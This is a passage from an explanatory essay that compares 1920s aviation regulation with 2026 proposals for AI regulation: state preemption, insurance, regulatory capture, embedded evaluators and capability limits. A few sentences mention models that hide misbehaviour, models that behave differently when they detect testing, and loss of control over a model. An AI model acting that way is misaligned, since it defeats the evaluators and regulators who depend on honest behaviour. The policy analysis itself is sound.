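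OpenAI and some of its leaders have also worked against state regulation more broadly. In March 2025 the company proposed that the White House give AI developers relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Brockman, who co-wrote the November memo, was among the first funders of Leading the Future, a political fund created in 2025 to oppose a patchwork of state AI rules. Opposing state laws is consistent with wanting a single national law, but until Congress passes one, defeating a state bill leaves that state with fewer rules.

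The argument for preemption has hardly changed since air carriers made it in the 1920s. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) assessed Senator Maria Cantwell's framework for frontier AI in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* and argued that a federal law must preempt state laws because a patchwork of regulation is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

Anthropic's position on preemption has been less steady than its support for testing. Amodei publicly opposed a 2025 attempt to block state AI regulation without putting any federal law in place. Draft federal legislation from Anthropic later leaked, and it contained a broad preemption clause. Amodei has since conceded that the clause was too broad and that the company should not have presented the text as a complete bill, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), a Chinese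 news report that reprints his post in translation. He defended Anthropic's earlier approach as a pragmatic search for the strictest rules that could pass, and acknowledged that both opponents of regulation and some safety advocates had criticised it.

Amodei's present view is close to the opposite of the air carriers'. In passages from Part 2 quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that a federal law should mainly be "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He adds that obeying AI regulations should not protect a company from lawsuits when its carelessness causes harm. Preemption and protection from liability would both be worth a great deal to an AI company, so this is a costly position for one to take. The leaked draft is a reason to judge Anthropic by the bills it supports as well as by its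 essays.

The industry is also divided over which countries and companies should have access to advanced AI. In a second post, Parekh writes that Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, have disagreed all year about China and open-source AI. Amodei supports tighter export controls on the advanced chips that Nvidia sells. Outside the industry, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismisses Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic.

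### The White House accord and Congress

So far these requests have led to a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft did not sign. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that asks companies for "four layers of controls and auditing", including assessments by outsiders and independent supervision at board level. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary in law (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

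The signatories and the White House differed over what should follow. The accord refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks treated the accord as evidence that the companies were already "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang said that "safety is how trust is earned". Hoover made a similar case for inspection, but he meant inspections that federal law would require.

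By early December, Congress had passed no new law in response. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first call to slow down, VandeHei and Allen found "no new laws, no real enforcement". Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, attributes the lack of legislation to Republicans who followed Trump's lead in dismissing calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their leaders have also called for a bill, though Trump may resist one. Amodei expects the next few months to be busy for AI legislation and says he will be closely involved in both the states and Washington.

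## Where does the comparison between aviation in 1926 and AI hold, and where does it fail?

An aviation firm might have wanted regulation for five reasons. AI companies clearly share two of them, the need for insurance and the wish for a single national rule. The other three apply less well to AI companies or are disputed.

| Motive | Aviation in the 1920s | AI in 2026 | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
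| Customers' trust | Crashes scared passengers away | Huge consumer use, more caution in high-stakes work | Partly |
| One national rule | Firms feared conflicting state laws | Some states already have AI laws | Yes |
| Insurance | Most underwriters had withdrawn | Insurers are excluding AI risks | Yes |
| Public infrastructure | No airline would pay for shared airways | Investors pay for computing | Hardly |
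| Fewer cheap rivals | Inspection was hardest on surplus aircraft | Testing costs could burden small developers | Disputed |

### Trust, insurance and public money

Airlines in the 1920s needed public confidence because they had very few passengers. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, although no federal inspector had certified its models. People will try a chatbot without anyone vouching for it because a bad answer usually does the user little harm, whereas a passenger who chose a bad aircraft could die.

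Brundage and colleagues argue that weak outside scrutiny holds AI back in high-stakes settings such as hospitals and government agencies. The legal standard of reasonable care in using a frontier model is unsettled, so a court might later find a buyer negligent. An independent audit would give many buyers one assessment to rely on and a record that they had taken care. It would also help careful developers, who now pay for safety while less careful rivals make the same claims more cheaply. Established flying companies had much the same problem with barnstormers. It is unclear how much business AI companies lose in this way, and their growth suggests that they need outside assurance less than the airlines did.

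AI companies may need voters' confidence more than customers' confidence. Parekh notes that candidates for governor who promised tougher rules on data centres won in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November 2026. A safety law might calm some of the opposition to data centres, though it would do nothing about electricity bills or land use.

The comparison holds best for insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in July that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risks. By November, exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and most clients hadn't checked their cover, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes four government measures to build a market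 for AI insurance.

Insurers can't price the risk of AI, just as they couldn't price the risk of flying in the 1920s. Brundage and colleagues compare AI insurance to early cyber insurance, which struggled until standard security assessments produced enough data. Insurers could offer better terms to businesses that used audited models. But the worst AI losses could be far larger than those from any crash of the 1920s. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's filing for its public share offering warned that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity. Inspection could make such a loss less likely, but it would not give insurers the money to cover it.

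AI companies have, if anything, a stronger reason to want one national rule than air carriers did. Air carriers in 1921 mostly feared state rules that did not yet exist, whereas California and New York already have transparency laws for AI developers. The two laws are similar, though, so complying with both may not be very hard.

AI companies need public infrastructure much less than airlines did. Night flying depended on beacons that no single airline would pay for, while private investors finance the computers that train AI. The nearest equivalent to a beacon is the science of testing models, since every developer could use a better test, no matter who paid for it. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the government's main evaluator to be a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal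 body that tests frontier models. That would be useful to the companies, but they can build and sell models without it.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture think the companies want to remove cheaper rivals. In a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, David Sacks wrote of Amodei's plan, "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb." If an audit cost $5 million, a company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on the audit, and a company with revenue of $10 million would spend half. Sacks adds that the plan can't work for the many small custom models that businesses now use, because a large lab has only one family of models to test.

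Erick Erickson, a conservative columnist, takes the argument further in The Vindicator's *Should our federal government regulate artificial intelligence?* (2026). He contrasts audits with legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does and so would cost a large company more. He thinks the most exposed competitor is Meta, whose freely downloadable models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But by his figures Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. Meta would have more trouble with an order to withdraw an unsafe model, since it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

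Antitrust concerns add to the suspicion. Amodei wrote in September that the government should mediate or enable talks between competitors about pace, and Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel". Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has asked whether new regulation combined with special antitrust treatment would shield established companies from competition, as Gregory Lyakhov reports in The Patriot Post's *Why Are AI Companies Begging Washington to Regulate Them?* (2026).

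Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but wants the government to do more. He believes Amodei is sincere, but objects that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic, partly by making rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does. He also argues that an industry should not design its own regulation. He would rather the FTC enforce the law more aggressively and hold companies liable for harm.

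Karpf also doubts that evaluators embedded in AI companies would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He expects that an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of the pay would eventually apply for one. Bank supervisors have the force of law behind them. Karpf expects evaluators without it to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

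Amodei answers part of this criticism in his November essay, because he asks for a law on embedded evaluators and would leave companies open to lawsuits. But a law would not close the pay gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest a waiting period for anyone who moves between an auditor and an AI company, in either direction.

The usual reply to Sacks is that small developers would be exempt. Amodei's June proposal covered only models above a threshold of computing power, and an article in Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter burdens on companies that are not at the frontier. A draft House bill from June 2026 also concentrates on frontier developers and leaves out most businesses that only deploy AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Exemptions like these would protect most of the small custom models Sacks is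 concerned about, but a challenger that crossed the threshold would face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

Safety advocates answer Sacks differently, saying that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen point to models that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. If small models are dangerous, exempting them leaves a gap in the law, but covering them brings back the costs Sacks objects to. A threshold based on what a model can do, rather than on the computing power behind it, would target the danger better, but a small developer could not be sure of staying below it.

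Aviation's history supports some arguments on each side. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which Erickson cites, is a good example of capture, but its power to keep out new airlines did not come from safety licensing. Under the 1926 Act, the Aeronautics Branch approved hundreds of aircraft types within a few years, which suggests the market was not closed. Sacks could more fairly point to the itinerant pilots, who bore much of the burden of the new rules and were not represented at Hoover's July 1921 meeting. Supporters of exemptions could reply that the Branch let people fly for pleasure in unlicensed aircraft. MacCracken helped write the law as a private lawyer, ran the Branch and then represented airlines, a career that fits Karpf's fear of a revolving door.

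Neither Amodei nor OpenAI has asked for a regulator that could reject a safe newcomer because existing companies already met demand. Limits on the pace of development come closer to economic regulation. They would bind the leading company first and let others catch up, so they would be a poor way to protect its lead. But they might spare the few companies near the limit from outspending one another, much as the Board's control of fares protected airlines from price competition.

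### Accidents, victims and uses

A plane crash has a time, a place and a death toll, and it usually leaves wreckage to examine. Some AI incidents are similar, such as an attack on a computer network. Other harms are spread across many people and hard to trace. Brundage and colleagues include one of these, emotional dependence on chatbots, among the risks that auditors should cover, but they leave out more diffuse effects, such as a gradual loss of skills as people hand analytical work to AI.

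A law written for disasters can miss smaller or more diffuse harms. According to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, that proposed federal law reserves its strongest powers for the risk of a single incident that causes at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in property damage. A slight harm to a million people would not qualify. A crash like the one that killed Knute Rockne and seven others in 1931 would not qualify either, though that crash put the Aeronautics Branch under intense public pressure.

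Some of the harms that AI companies fear most, such as losing control of a model, have no accident record. Aviation regulators could learn from both crashes and near misses, but for these harms AI regulators may have only near misses to rely on. A drop in reported near misses is also harder to interpret than a drop in plane crashes. According to the same post, fewer reports of misbehaviour could mean either that models were behaving better or that they were hiding it better.

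Aircraft endanger mainly the people aboard and those below. Passengers can refuse to fly, so an airline with a bad record loses business, and in the 1920s safety was largely good for profit. An AI-enabled cyberattack or engineered disease could harm people who had never used AI. They could not protect themselves by refusing to buy it, and customers might keep buying a product that mainly endangered others. The aviation firms' commercial motive is therefore a weaker guide to how AI companies will behave, and the case for a law is stronger.

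An AI model can also do damage before anyone sells it, while an aircraft in its maker's hangar endangers hardly anyone. Parekh explains that Amodei now wants developers to assess each frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, because such a model can go wrong or be stolen as easily as a released one.

Certification is easier for a product with a defined use. An inspector in 1927 knew that an aircraft had to take off, stay up and land, and could ask a pilot to fly figure-eights. A single AI model may write software, advise patients and control other programs, so Brundage and colleagues want an audit of the underlying model along with separate checks in each risky field. Developers also change their systems so often that an audit's findings may be out of date within days or weeks. Some models pick up on signs that they are being tested and may behave differently as a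 result, which makes a certificate less informative.

### Certifying a product and limiting its capability

The 1926 Act set no limit on how capable aircraft could become, and it did not require the Secretary of Commerce to cap their speed or size. Airliners grew much larger over the following decade, and manufacturers could still get sound designs certified.

The newest AI proposals would limit capability itself. In September Amodei suggested two ways to slow development: restrict the computing power that companies use to make models more capable, or block models that reach a capability threshold without matching safety and security. Parekh reports that Amodei now prefers the second because it rewards companies for making models safer. Parekh calls the result "something close to a license to train", since an agency could stop a training run even without an imminent danger. As with certification,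 though, a developer may continue once it proves that its safeguards are adequate.

OpenAI's reasoning departs further from aviation. Altman and Brockman warn that people might be unable to control even a "perfectly aligned AI", meaning one that reliably does what people intend, if it were far beyond their understanding. This gives a reason to hold back a model that is vastly more capable than any person, even if it passes every safety test. An airworthiness inspector would approve an aircraft that passed every test, however capable it was.

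Constantin notes that OpenAI leaves it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, a decision that involves more than engineering. The 1926 Act is no precedent for that choice. It also gives no guidance on measuring general ability, for which OpenAI proposes perplexity, its "closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, which is only indirectly related to how much harm the model could do.

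### What the government knew and could offer

In 1926 the federal government knew a lot about flying. The Army and Navy had their own pilots and engineers, the Post Office had run the airmail for years, and NACA researched aeronautics. Few governments have comparable knowledge of frontier AI. Brundage and colleagues think most will struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, which is one reason they favour private auditors under public supervision. Even so, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then addressed them.

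The government of 1926 also had more to offer the firms it regulated. Airlines were weak and accepted inspection from the same government that lit their routes and paid them to carry mail. Leading AI companies are rich, and Karpf observes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while it asked for a slower pace. The most valuable things Washington could give them are relief from state laws and permission to coordinate with competitors. These legal concessions would cost the Treasury little, but they might leave the public with weaker protection or less competition.

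### Three likenesses that remain

Congress again has to choose between state rules and a national one. The June draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. In return, states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A later Senate draft would also override state AI laws but would give the government power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

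The politics of the House draft also resemble those of the 1920s. The Institute for Law & AI reports that Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that preempted state laws. Trahan wrote that the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model and its cybersecurity abilities persuaded her to join him. The loss of the *Shenandoah* likewise finally led Congress to pass a law that its supporters had been drafting for years.

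Regulators in both cases have depended on the makers' own reports. Section 3(b) of the 1926 Act let the Secretary accept examinations by a manufacturer's staff. Nearly a century later, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, and Brundage and colleagues treat the crashes as a warning about excessive self-certification. They found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators of AI had no more access to models than ordinary users did. Developers who granted more access could strongly influence what the evaluators examined and published. Anthropic has since begun to work with embedded evaluators, Amodei writes, though no law yet requires it to.

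The same department may also end up both promoting AI and policing it. CAISI belongs to the Department of Commerce, as the Aeronautics Branch did, and its name includes both standards and innovation. If it became the government's main evaluator, its staff might have to disclose a serious flaw in an American model while their department was helping American companies sell AI abroad. Lyakhov raises the related problem that companies could cite government approval when something went wrong. In 1935, the Commerce Department had to investigate a crash that its own weather reports had contributed to. An AI agency would have a similar conflict of interest if it led the investigation of a harmful model it had approved.
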